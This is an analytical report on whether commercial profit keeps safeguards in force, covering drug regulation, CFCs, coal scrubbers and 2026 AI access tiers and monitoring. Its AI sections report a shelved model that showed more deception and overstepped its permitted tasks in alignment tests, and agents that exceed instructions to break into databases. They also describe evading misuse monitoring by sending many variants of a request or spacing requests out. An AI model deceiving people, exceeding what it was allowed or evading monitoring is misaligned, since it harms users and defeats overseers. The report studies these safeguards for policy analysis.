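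The harms predicted in the safety warnings don't seem to have occurred. *The Effect of the Rx-to-OTC Switch of Loratadine* (2005) followed allergy patients for a year before and a year after their insurers responded to the switch. Prescriptions for Claritin and similar drugs fell by about half, even in plans that hadn't changed their terms. Use of asthma drugs and antibiotics also fell, when it should have risen if patients had been treating their allergies badly. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the researchers chose patients who had filled at least two allergy prescriptions in 2002, and some of them would have needed fewer the next year anyway. The study also didn't count doctor visits or over-the-counter purchases.

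Keeping the drugs on prescription may have caused deaths, because people who couldn't easily get them took older pills that cause drowsiness and then drove or operated machinery. Health economists who simulated selling the whole class over the counter estimated that it would save society about $4 billion a year and add about 135,000 years of healthy life. They put the saving at $100 per allergy sufferer, which implies about 40 million sufferers and a health gain of a little more than one day each. The estimate depends heavily on how many accidents the older pills cause and how many people would give them up. If it's even roughly right, the restriction was doing more harm than good by 2001.

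The same advisers had judged all three drugs on the same day, which makes a useful comparison:

| Drug | Vote for over-the-counter sale, May 2001 | FDA approval for over-the-counter sale | Generic competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 19 to 4 | November 2002 | Patent expired in December 2002 |
| Zyrtec | 19 to 4 | November 2007 | Patent expired in December 2007 |
| Allegra | 18 to 5 | January 2011 | Prescription copies on sale from 2005 |

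Zyrtec got the same vote as Claritin but stayed prescription-only for five years longer, until its patent was about to expire. It's hard to see how a safety concern could explain that timing. Allegra fits this pattern less well, because it stayed prescription-only for more than five years after generic competition began. The end of a patent removes one reason to keep a drug prescription-only, but somebody still has to apply for the switch to over-the-counter sale.

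### OxyContin's new tablet

OxyContin is a powerful opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Each tablet released its dose over 12 hours, but people found they could crush it and snort or inject the whole dose at once. Misuse was widely known by 2001. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to a federal charge of misbranding the drug by misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

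In August 2010 Purdue replaced the original OxyContin with a tablet that was hard to crush and turned into a gel when wet. The main patent on the original was due to expire on 16 April 2013. That day the FDA announced that Purdue had withdrawn the original for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and that the agency would not approve generic copies of it.

That finding was worth a great deal to Purdue. Other companies can copy a drug that was withdrawn for commercial reasons, but not one withdrawn for safety reasons. Without the finding, cheap copies of the crushable tablet could have gone on sale. Purdue's new tablet had its own patents, which ran for years longer.

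The safety gain was real, at least for OxyContin itself. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed people entering treatment for opioid dependence and reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug had fallen from 35.6% to 12.8%. They also interviewed a smaller group who had misused both versions. About a quarter had found a way round the new design, and two-thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

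Two later studies suggest that this switching was deadly. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula found that after 2010, heroin deaths rose faster in American states where more people had misused OxyContin. They concluded that the new tablet caused a substantial share of the national increase. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found that heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, the month after the change. They estimated that each opioid death the new tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

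Neither study can rule out the effects of everything else that was changing, including the supply of heroin. But their methods have different weaknesses, and their results support the same conclusion. In 2020 most members of an FDA advisory panel accepted that the new tablet had reduced snorting and injecting, but not that it had reduced overdoses.

But these studies measure the effect of removing the crushable tablet in 2010, while the FDA was deciding in 2013 whether to let it return. By then many users had already moved to heroin. Cheap crushable tablets would probably not have brought them back, but might have drawn in new users. So the 2013 decision could have been right even if the 2010 change saved few lives.

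The FDA didn't accept every argument of this kind. Endo Pharmaceuticals, which had much the same commercial interest as Purdue, had redesigned its own opioid, Opana ER, and asked the agency to block copies of the original on safety grounds. In May 2013 the FDA refused because it didn't think the evidence showed that the new version was safer. Its doubts proved justified when people learned to inject the new Opana, which contributed to an outbreak of HIV in rural Indiana. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling it.

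The refusal makes it less likely that the FDA was simply doing Purdue a favour. But Purdue sold the crushable tablet for nine years after its misuse became widely known, and stopped selling it less than three years before competitors could copy it. Designing and testing a new tablet takes time, which may account for much of the delay. A company that cared only about blocking copies could also have waited a year or two longer. The timing suited Purdue's income, but the evidence for a purely commercial motive is weaker than with Claritin.

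### GHB in two schedules

American law places stricter controls on drugs that people are likely to misuse, and sorts them into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and doctors can't prescribe them. Drugs in Schedules II to V have medical uses, and the controls loosen as the number rises.

Gamma-hydroxybutyric acid, or GHB, is in both Schedule I and Schedule III. Some people took this sedative to get high or build muscle, and rapists slipped it into victims' drinks. In its rule *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2000), the Drug Enforcement Administration counted 65 deaths and more than 5,700 overdoses and police encounters involving GHB. But GHB also helps people with cataplexy, a symptom of the sleep disorder narcolepsy in which muscles suddenly go weak. One patient had 20 to 40 complete collapses a day without medication.

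A small company, Orphan Medical, was developing GHB as a treatment when Congress began to consider putting it in Schedule I, which would have ended the project. Its chief executive, John Bullion, told Pena (2002) that the company "got wind of the bill" and approached the members of Congress behind it. In 2000 Congress adopted the FDA's proposal to put GHB in Schedule I but any approved medicine containing it in Schedule III. The FDA approved Orphan Medical's version, Xyrem, in July 2002.

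Xyrem, Orphan Medical's form of GHB, doesn't pose the same risk as the illicit drug. That gave a safety reason for the exemption the company lobbied for and won, even though it looks like a favour to a valuable customer. The health department told the DEA that none of the reported abuse involved GHB from authorised studies. GHB was easy to make from a cheap industrial solvent, so there was little reason to steal it from patients. Orphan Medical also agreed to supply Xyrem through a single pharmacy that kept a register of doctors and patients, and the DEA later found almost no diversion or abuse.

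The split schedule doesn't favour Xyrem over an approved copy either, because the rule puts any approved medicine containing GHB in Schedule III. It does stop pharmacists from making a cheap version from the raw chemical. This barrier became more valuable as Xyrem's price rose, and by 2016 the drug's sales had passed $1 billion a year. The split has lasted 26 years, but the reason for it remains, since people can still make GHB at home. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence about the influence of money.

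### Cannabis

The United States put cannabis in Schedule I in 1970, alongside heroin. By August 2023, when the federal health department recommended moving it to Schedule III, state laws allowed about 30,000 practitioners to recommend it to more than six million patients. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the Schedule I criterion that a drug has no accepted medical use.

Progress since then has been slow. The government proposed the change in May 2024 and received more than 43,500 comments. A judge suspended the hearing in January 2025, and the DEA's only administrative judge retired that July. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the process.

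On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that FDA-approved cannabis medicines and cannabis products covered by a state medical licence would move to Schedule III immediately. All other cannabis stayed in Schedule I, including recreational cannabis that is legal under state law.

A new hearing on moving the rest began at the end of June. The DEA, which was defending the proposal, admitted only outside parties that opposed it (Law360's *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings*). In September three of them won a pause because a government watchdog had found gaps in the procedures for scheduling drugs. The watchdog made no finding about cannabis (Hasse, 2026, *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*).

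The judge refused in October to reopen the hearing but allowed more written arguments (NORML, 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*). By 6 November the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for his recommendation (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*). Cannabis businesses have sued over the rescheduling rules, and the DEA is contesting the lawsuits (Angell, 2026, *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules*).

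Cannabis sellers have a large financial interest in the outcome, mainly because Section 280E of the tax code stops businesses that sell Schedule I or II drugs from deducting ordinary expenses such as rent and wages. Suppose a shop sells $1 million of cannabis that cost it $600,000 and spends another $300,000 on rent and wages. Its profit is $100,000, but it pays tax on $400,000. At the federal rate of 21%, it owes $84,000, compared with $21,000 if it could deduct those expenses. The April order freed licensed medical sellers from this rule (Houck 2026, *FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Those Subject to State-Issued Licenses Rescheduled*), but recreational sellers still have to follow it (Saul Ewing, *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*).

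Companies that make approved medicines from cannabis or its ingredients have the opposite interest. They pay for clinical trials, while a dispensary can sell a similar substance without any. The law firm Gibson Dunn expects companies developing such medicines to press the FDA for tougher enforcement against unapproved products (*DEA Downschedules State Medical Marijuana to Schedule III*, 2026). In 2016 Insys Therapeutics gave $500,000 to the campaign against legalising recreational cannabis in Arizona, saying the measure would fail to protect children. The company had just won approval for a medicine containing synthetic THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. Voters narrowly rejected the measure.

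In 2018 the DEA also put certain approved medicines containing cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound from cannabis, in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule, while cannabis itself stayed in Schedule I (Pierre-Louis, Sobczak and Crow, *DEA Final Order Creates Federal Pathway for Medical Marijuana*).

But these companies are too small and too recent to explain a restriction that has lasted more than half a century. For most of that time, hardly anyone earned money from keeping cannabis in Schedule I, and a growing industry lost money because of it. International treaties, slow procedures and public disapproval seem to have been enough to keep it there. So a restriction outlasting its reason doesn't prove that someone profits from it. The evidence from Claritin and Zyrtec is stronger because the restriction ended when the income from it ended.

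### Why the airport shoe rule ended

A government agency will sometimes end a restriction that brings in revenue. The TSA made American air passengers take off their shoes and sold an exemption through PreCheck, yet it ended the rule for everyone in July 2025.

One explanation is that little money was at stake. At its usual rate of enrolment, PreCheck brings in at most $260 million a year, while the TSA spends more than $10 billion, and the shoe rule accounted for only a small part of PreCheck's income. Even if ending the shoe rule caused all of the early drop in enrolment, the TSA lost about $5 million a year.

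Kristi Noem, whose decision it was, also didn't depend on the fee. As head of the department that includes the TSA, she could take credit for ending an unpopular rule, and travellers' gratitude probably mattered more to her than a few million dollars in fees. The TSA had already exempted young children and older passengers without charging them, which suggests it wasn't keeping the restriction for the money.

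If the rule ended because scanners improved, as officials said, this is a case of good calibration. But if the auditors' reported doubts about the scanners were right, the rule ended while it was still useful, and the income from PreCheck was too small to keep it in place.

Tullock's theory doesn't predict that the shoe rule would last. Nobody had bought an asset whose value depended on other people taking off their shoes. PreCheck members had paid for up to five years in advance, but none could lose more than $85, and they had no say in the decision. Schering-Plough, by contrast, had billions of dollars at stake, and the FDA was waiting for its application.

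## The argument that profit makes safeguards durable

The shoe rule ended on one official's decision, and hardly anyone stood to lose money by it. People who want a useful protection to last might therefore prefer one that somebody profits from. Their argument has three premises:

1. Competition makes firms cut safeguards that only cost them money.
2. A safeguard that earns money has defenders inside the firm or the industry.
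3. Those defenders preserve the protection and not only the income.

The third premise is easy to overlook. Without it, the argument shows only that a rule will remain in place, which helps nobody if the rule has stopped protecting people. The argument is about whether a safeguard survives, while the earlier point that income from blocking can offset harm a company ignores was about how strict the safeguard is.

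### Why a firm might drop a safeguard it believes in

Suppose two AI companies each have sales of 100. A safeguard costs 5 to run and saves its owner 10 in lawsuits and lost reputation. It also annoys customers, and if only one company has it, customers worth 15 move to the other.

| | Company A earns | Company B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the safeguard | 105 | 105 |
| Only A has it | 90 | 115 |
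| Neither has it | 100 | 100 |

The companies do better if both keep the safeguard than if both drop it. But each company earns 10 more by dropping its own, whatever its rival does. A law binding both companies would solve this problem. So would a safeguard that brought in more than 10, perhaps from customers who pay for an exemption, because each company would then keep it regardless of what the other did.

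Now suppose the danger passes and the safeguard no longer saves the company anything. It still costs 5 to run and 15 in lost customers, so the company will drop it unless it brings in more than 20. In this example, a company that earns between 10 and 20 from the safeguard keeps it while the danger lasts and drops it afterwards. A company that earns more than 20 keeps it for the money alone, so the case for profitable safeguards is strongest when the profit is modest.

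### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In the summer of 2026, a costly safeguard came under real competitive pressure. Many businesses use AI models under zero data retention agreements, which require the provider to discard each prompt and answer after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it required all prompts and answers for these models to be stored for 30 days. The rule overrode existing agreements, and customers could not opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

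Anthropic wanted the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. A filter that keeps no record of the requests it has checked can't detect these repeated attempts.

Anthropic's data retention rule brought in no revenue and put customers off. Microsoft reportedly restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy (TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). Banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because of privacy rules, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic had said in an August risk report that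 the policy posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it announced a competing design, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across a customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, guessed on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its policy because "they'll see it in the revenue" (Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*).

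On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search it for signs of misuse, but the alerts go to the customer's security staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. A public beta opened on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

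Anthropic was working on the new design before OpenAI made its announcement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* relayed a report that Anthropic had been developing it with regulated customers for months. OpenAI's announcement came only thirteen days before Anthropic's, so it can at most have sped up the work. The pressure came mainly from customers, who could take their business elsewhere.

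### Whether the change cost any protection

The four arrangements differ in what the monitoring can detect and in who looks at the results:

| | Looks for patterns across requests | Where the data stays | Who can read flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | No | Nowhere, after processing | Nobody at the provider |
| Anthropic's June rule | Yes | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
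| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Yes | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Yes | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff |

Anthropic kept the search for patterns over time, the part of the June rule it had called essential. How well the search works is now harder to judge, because an attacker could escape a short search by spacing requests out, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far back it looks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out this gap and notes that Anthropic never explained why it had originally chosen 30 days.

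Handing the review to the customer may be an improvement when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's login details and uses them to run an attack, the bank's staff are well placed to notice that the requests don't look like normal work. The same goes for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and breaks into a database. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the new monitoring also looks for this.

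However, the arrangement is weaker when the culprit works for the customer, or is the customer, because the alert could then go to the culprit. The customer's team is supposed to report back to Anthropic, but a guilty team has reason to say the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI's design, as described, handles this better. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself receives the type and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

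The clearest loss of protection lasted almost twelve weeks. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced this arrangement, also said it was "not sufficient" to check each interaction separately and then discard it. Anthropic was therefore offering some of its largest customers an arrangement that it considered inadequate. It kept its filters on individual requests, and its *Covered Models* reserves the right to withdraw the waiver if anyone misuses it. The 30-day rule remained the default for everyone else.

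Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the waiver did any harm. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes notable misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that ends just before the waiver began. Only one of its cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and in it someone was illicitly using a model's answers to train another model. The low count could mean that the June rule was deterring attackers, or that attackers preferred cheaper models and the rule was never much needed.

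Competition suspended the monitoring for some customers and changed who reads the alerts, but it didn't end the monitoring. The monitoring may have survived because customers wanted it too, once they controlled the data. The head of security at Wells Fargo, one of the banks that advised on the design, said that "our industry needs" these safeguards. A company will find it harder to drop a protection its customers asked for than one they only tolerate.

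### Costly safeguards that firms kept

Two other decisions from 2026 count against the idea that competition always removes a safeguard that only costs money.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed that the model had shown more deception and more trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI gave up sales of its newest model while its rivals were releasing theirs.

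But OpenAI also had a selfish reason to wait. Businesses don't want to buy a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so releasing it could have cost more than holding it back. In the example of the two companies, this makes the saving from the safeguard larger than 10. The cost of waiting was also fairly short-lived, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

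The Chinese company Moonshot had less to gain directly. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot made the model less useful to security firms that test their clients' defences, even though most of the harm from a hacker using Kimi would fall on people outside the company.

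Moonshot probably didn't give up much. The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on the same test, so buyers and criminals still got a far better hacking tool. Moonshot also released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in early November, and anyone who has them can train the missing skills back in. Both decisions were only weeks old by December 2026, too recent to test whether a safeguard lasts.

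These cases suggest a weaker version of the first premise. Firms limit what they will spend on a safeguard, and competition lowers that limit. Meta set such a limit openly when it told the team vetting suspicious advertisers how much revenue the team was allowed to cost the company. A cheap safeguard can survive for years without earning anything, and so can one that protects the firm as well as the public. The safeguards most at risk are those like the June rule, which place a large burden on customers to protect other people.

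### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of how commercial support keeps rules in force. Yandle was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he wrote it. He had concluded that companies and unions want regulators to give them "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the day 5093*, 2025).

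The name comes from laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had the money and the motive to lobby quietly for them. According to the Cato Institute's summary, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, rules with both kinds of supporter tend to "emerge and endure".

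The theory is hard to test because almost any rule makes money for somebody, so anyone who starts with rules that have lasted will usually find a bootlegger who profits from them. Profit also can't be the only reason rules last, since cannabis stayed in Schedule I for decades when hardly anyone profited from the restriction. Better evidence would come from a rule that lost its commercial supporters but kept its moral ones.

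Something close to that happened in Indiana, where shops couldn't sell alcohol to take away on Sundays until 2018. The ban's main commercial defenders were the state's legal liquor shops. If they opened for a seventh day, they would have to pay more wages to sell much the same amount of drink, and supermarkets that were open anyway would take some of the trade. In late 2017 the liquor shops' trade association agreed to accept Sunday sales if the supermarkets stopped asking to sell cold beer. Attempts to lift the ban had failed for years, but the legislature lifted it within a few months of the deal.

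Religious opinion in Indiana can't have changed much in those months, so the liquor shops had probably been keeping the ban in place. That is good support for the second premise. It gives less reason to hope that commercial support will preserve useful rules in particular, because the shops were defending their day off.

Yandle's original example is an even bigger problem for the third premise. The bootleggers made money on Sundays only because the law closed the legal shops and people kept drinking anyway. Proper enforcement would have put them out of business, so they had an interest in the ban being poorly enforced.

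### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, disputed the warning but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

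DuPont also looked for substitutes, then cut the work back around 1980. The candidates cost several times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while the cheaper chemicals were legal. Restricting CFCs would create a market for the substitutes. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

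James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explained DuPont's change of position mainly as a commercial strategy. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits and brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue. A ban would force customers to switch to newer, more expensive chemicals, which DuPont, with its research laboratories, could expect to sell. A cap on production would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency thought the makers might gain billions of dollars from the higher prices, but Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, which took away much of that gain.

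Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), was more sceptical of the commercial explanation. European officials suspected at the time that DuPont had secretly perfected a substitute, but Parson found little evidence of this. The British company ICI began producing one of the main substitutes on a commercial scale in 1990, at about the same time as DuPont, so DuPont doesn't seem to have had much of a lead. DuPont also had a defensive reason to want a treaty, because the United States might otherwise have restricted CFCs on its own while European companies remained free to make them.

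The order of events in March 1988 helps separate these explanations. Three senators had reminded DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, of the company's old promise, and on 4 March he told them that the evidence didn't justify stopping production. On 15 March a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

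DuPont's commercial position can't have changed much in those twenty days, but the evidence did, so new evidence seems to have determined when the company gave up CFCs. Commercial interest may still explain why it could give them up so quickly, because by then it expected to have something else to sell. Claritin's maker, by contrast, changed its mind when its patent was running out, although the evidence had changed little.

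After that, DuPont and its competitors spent heavily on factories for the substitutes, and they would have lost much of that investment if governments had let cheap CFCs back onto the market. Here Tullock's trap helped preserve a useful rule. The phase-out had both moral supporters and a rich industry behind it, and it has lasted. The second premise holds in this case even if Parson is right about 1986, because it requires only that the industry came to have an interest in keeping the rule, whatever its original reasons for supporting it.

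### The scrubber rule

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and causes acid rain. From 1971, new American power plants could release no more than 1.2 pounds of the gas for each million British thermal units of heat. A plant could meet the limit by installing a scrubber, which sprays the exhaust with water and lime or limestone to absorb the gas. It could also burn low-sulphur coal, which came mostly from the western states, and this was often cheaper.

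In 1977 Congress changed the law so that new plants had to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide, however clean their coal was. The Environmental Protection Agency set the percentage at between 70 and 90. In practice, every new coal plant needed a scrubber. Since a plant had to pay for one anyway, it had much less reason to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming if high-sulphur coal was available nearby.

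In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how this rule came about. Environmental groups wanted the best available technology on every plant, and eastern mining companies and the miners' union wanted to keep selling high-sulphur coal. Together they won the rule, which neither side would likely have won alone. Ackerman and Hassler estimated that it would cost electricity users billions of dollars more than necessary, and argued that it could make the air worse in parts of the East.

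Requiring scrubbers could increase total pollution because the rule applied only to new plants. Suppose that, for the same amount of heat, an old plant releases 5 pounds of sulphur dioxide, a new one burning western coal releases 1 pound, and a new one with a scrubber releases half a pound. The scrubber halves the pollution from each new plant, but it also makes new plants more expensive, so companies keep old ones running longer. If they put off replacing more than one old plant in nine, total pollution is higher than without the scrubbers.

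Later evidence supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue found in *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993) that the stricter rules for new plants raised the average age of power companies' equipment by about three years, but they found no clear effect on total emissions. If that's right, the extra spending did little or nothing to make the air cleaner overall, which is a poor result but not a disastrous one.

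The 1971 limit was already in force, and Congress could have tightened it and let each plant choose how to comply. Defenders of the coalition could reply that an imperfect rule backed by coal producers was better than a perfect one that Congress would never have passed, but that reply would be convincing only if the alternative had been no rule.

The requirement lasted thirteen years, until Congress dropped it in 1990 and set up a market in which power companies could trade permits to release sulphur dioxide. The older plants that now had to cut their emissions could choose how, and many switched to low-sulphur coal. Even then, politicians from high-sulphur coal states won extra permits for plants that installed scrubbers.

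### When defenders preserve the protection

Eastern coal producers gained from the scrubbers whether or not the air got cleaner, so they had no reason to mind that old plants stayed open. Their support kept the rule in force without keeping it effective. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim.

The argument holds in some cases, such as the CFC phase-out. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, where a tax and an approaching ban had made them expensive. Drivers could use smuggled CFCs to keep old car air conditioners running without switching to a substitute, so the chemical companies that made substitutes lost sales. Those companies pressed the government to catch the smugglers, because the enforcement that protected the ozone layer also protected their income.

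The cases differ in how a breach affects the defender's income. Smuggled CFCs cost DuPont money. Bootleggers profited from illegal Sunday drinking, and the mines could still sell high-sulphur coal to old plants that kept burning it.

Even DuPont had a financial interest in preventing only the harm that its new products avoided. Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The companies sold them for about two decades. DuPont and its competitor Honeywell supported limits on HFCs around the time they developed a patented replacement for use in car air conditioners. In 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs too.

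## AI access tiers in 2026 as a test

AI companies change their safeguards every few weeks, whereas rules on chemicals took decades to change. The restricted AI models of 2026 therefore provide many more decisions to compare, although the record covers only eight months. If money drives these safeguards, its influence should show in what a company charges, what it blocks, how soon it loosens its restrictions and whom it exempts.

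### How the tiers work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of one Anthropic model. Anthropic has updated both twice since June, as 5.1 and 5.2. Classifiers check every request to Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they also check whatever the model reads while it works, such as files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block.

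If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or building advanced AI models, a weaker Claude Opus model can answer instead of Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who build Fable into their own software have to set up this fallback themselves, or they get a refusal. Anthropic refuses outright any request that tries to extract the model's reasoning.

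The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

People whose work needs the blocked abilities can apply for an exemption. Security teams apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and life scientists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Exemptions can be partial. At the June launch, for example, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

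OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it started in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and approved users get fewer refusals on defensive security work. In April OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less of this work. It later made the scheme part of a wider security programme called Daybreak. OpenAI announced no fee for verification and promised $10 million in credits for cyber defence. It let individuals apply from the start, whereas Anthropic began with a small group of organisations.

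### What Anthropic charges for a blocked request

Whether blocking is profitable depends partly on how customers are billed. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In June, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens that a customer sent and $50 per million that the model wrote. The Decoder listed Opus 4.8, the fallback model, at half those prices.

At launch, if a classifier stopped a request before Fable had written anything, the customer paid Anthropic only for the answer from Opus. If the classifier stepped in partway through an answer, the customer paid for the text sent and for whatever Fable had already written. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) also describes a credit that cancelled the extra cost of moving a long conversation to another model.

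In late August Anthropic was still telling developers that refusals before any output were free, but it later began charging for some of them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists three categories in which the customer pays for both the blocked request and the fallback: biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Cybersecurity refusals are still free if they come before any output.

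The table shows figures for a customer who sends a 10,000-token document and would get a 1,000-token answer. The figures are based on Fable at $10 and $50, a fallback model at half the price, and no discounts for text that Anthropic has already processed.

| | Fable answers | Blocked under the June rule | Blocked for biology under the later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable reads the document | 10 cents | Free | 10 cents |
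| Fable writes the answer | 5 cents | – | – |
| The weaker model reads and answers | – | 7.5 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Total | 15 cents | 7.5 cents | 17.5 cents |

Under the June rule, each block halved Anthropic's income from the request. Under the later rule, at these prices, a blocked biology request brings in more than an answered one when the text sent is more than five times as long as the answer, which is common when people ask about documents. Anthropic also has to run the second model, so the extra income isn't all profit.

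Anthropic's safety reason for the change is that free refusals let someone send huge numbers of forbidden requests without paying for the failures, so a charge makes large-scale attempts expensive. It is sensible to charge only in categories where measured false positives are few. Anthropic says it does this, and that it leaves cybersecurity refusals free because it blocks honest users there more often.

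However, Anthropic uses "false positive" more narrowly than this report does. For version 5.1, it defined false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Anthropic deliberately blocks much of toxicology and drug design because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. A harmless toxicologist who is blocked may therefore not appear in Anthropic's count, and now pays for the refusal.

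The order of events counts in Anthropic's favour. It began charging for biology refusals only after it had cut them sharply in August. A company looking for income from refusals would have charged in June, when there were far more of them.

### What each view predicts

Companies might have these safeguards because restricting access earns them money, or because of the danger. Competition could also be a factor in either case, since it gives a company a reason to loosen restrictions.

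| | If income from the restriction drives it | If danger drives it | If competition drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The unrestricted version costs more | Both versions cost the same, apart from any cost of vetting | Prices fall |
| Scope | Blocks extend to harmless uses that threaten the company's income | Blocks follow the dangerous abilities, even where that loses sales | Blocks shrink where paying customers complain |
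| Speed of loosening | Slow, because the people blocked are possible buyers of an exemption | When detection improves or the danger passes | Fast, whether or not the danger has changed |
| Who gets an exemption | The customers who spend most | People who can use the ability to protect others, including some who can't pay | Customers who might leave |

### April to July

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, to a limited group of organisations that defend important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* gives the model's price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In early June Anthropic expanded the scheme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's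 *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

For those two months, the public couldn't use a model of this class at all. That helps show what a company would have sold without the restriction, which outsiders usually have to guess. Fable seems to have given people something they would otherwise have gone without, at least for a while. Anthropic might not have withheld such a model much longer as its competitors improved, so this comparison is weaker evidence about later versions.

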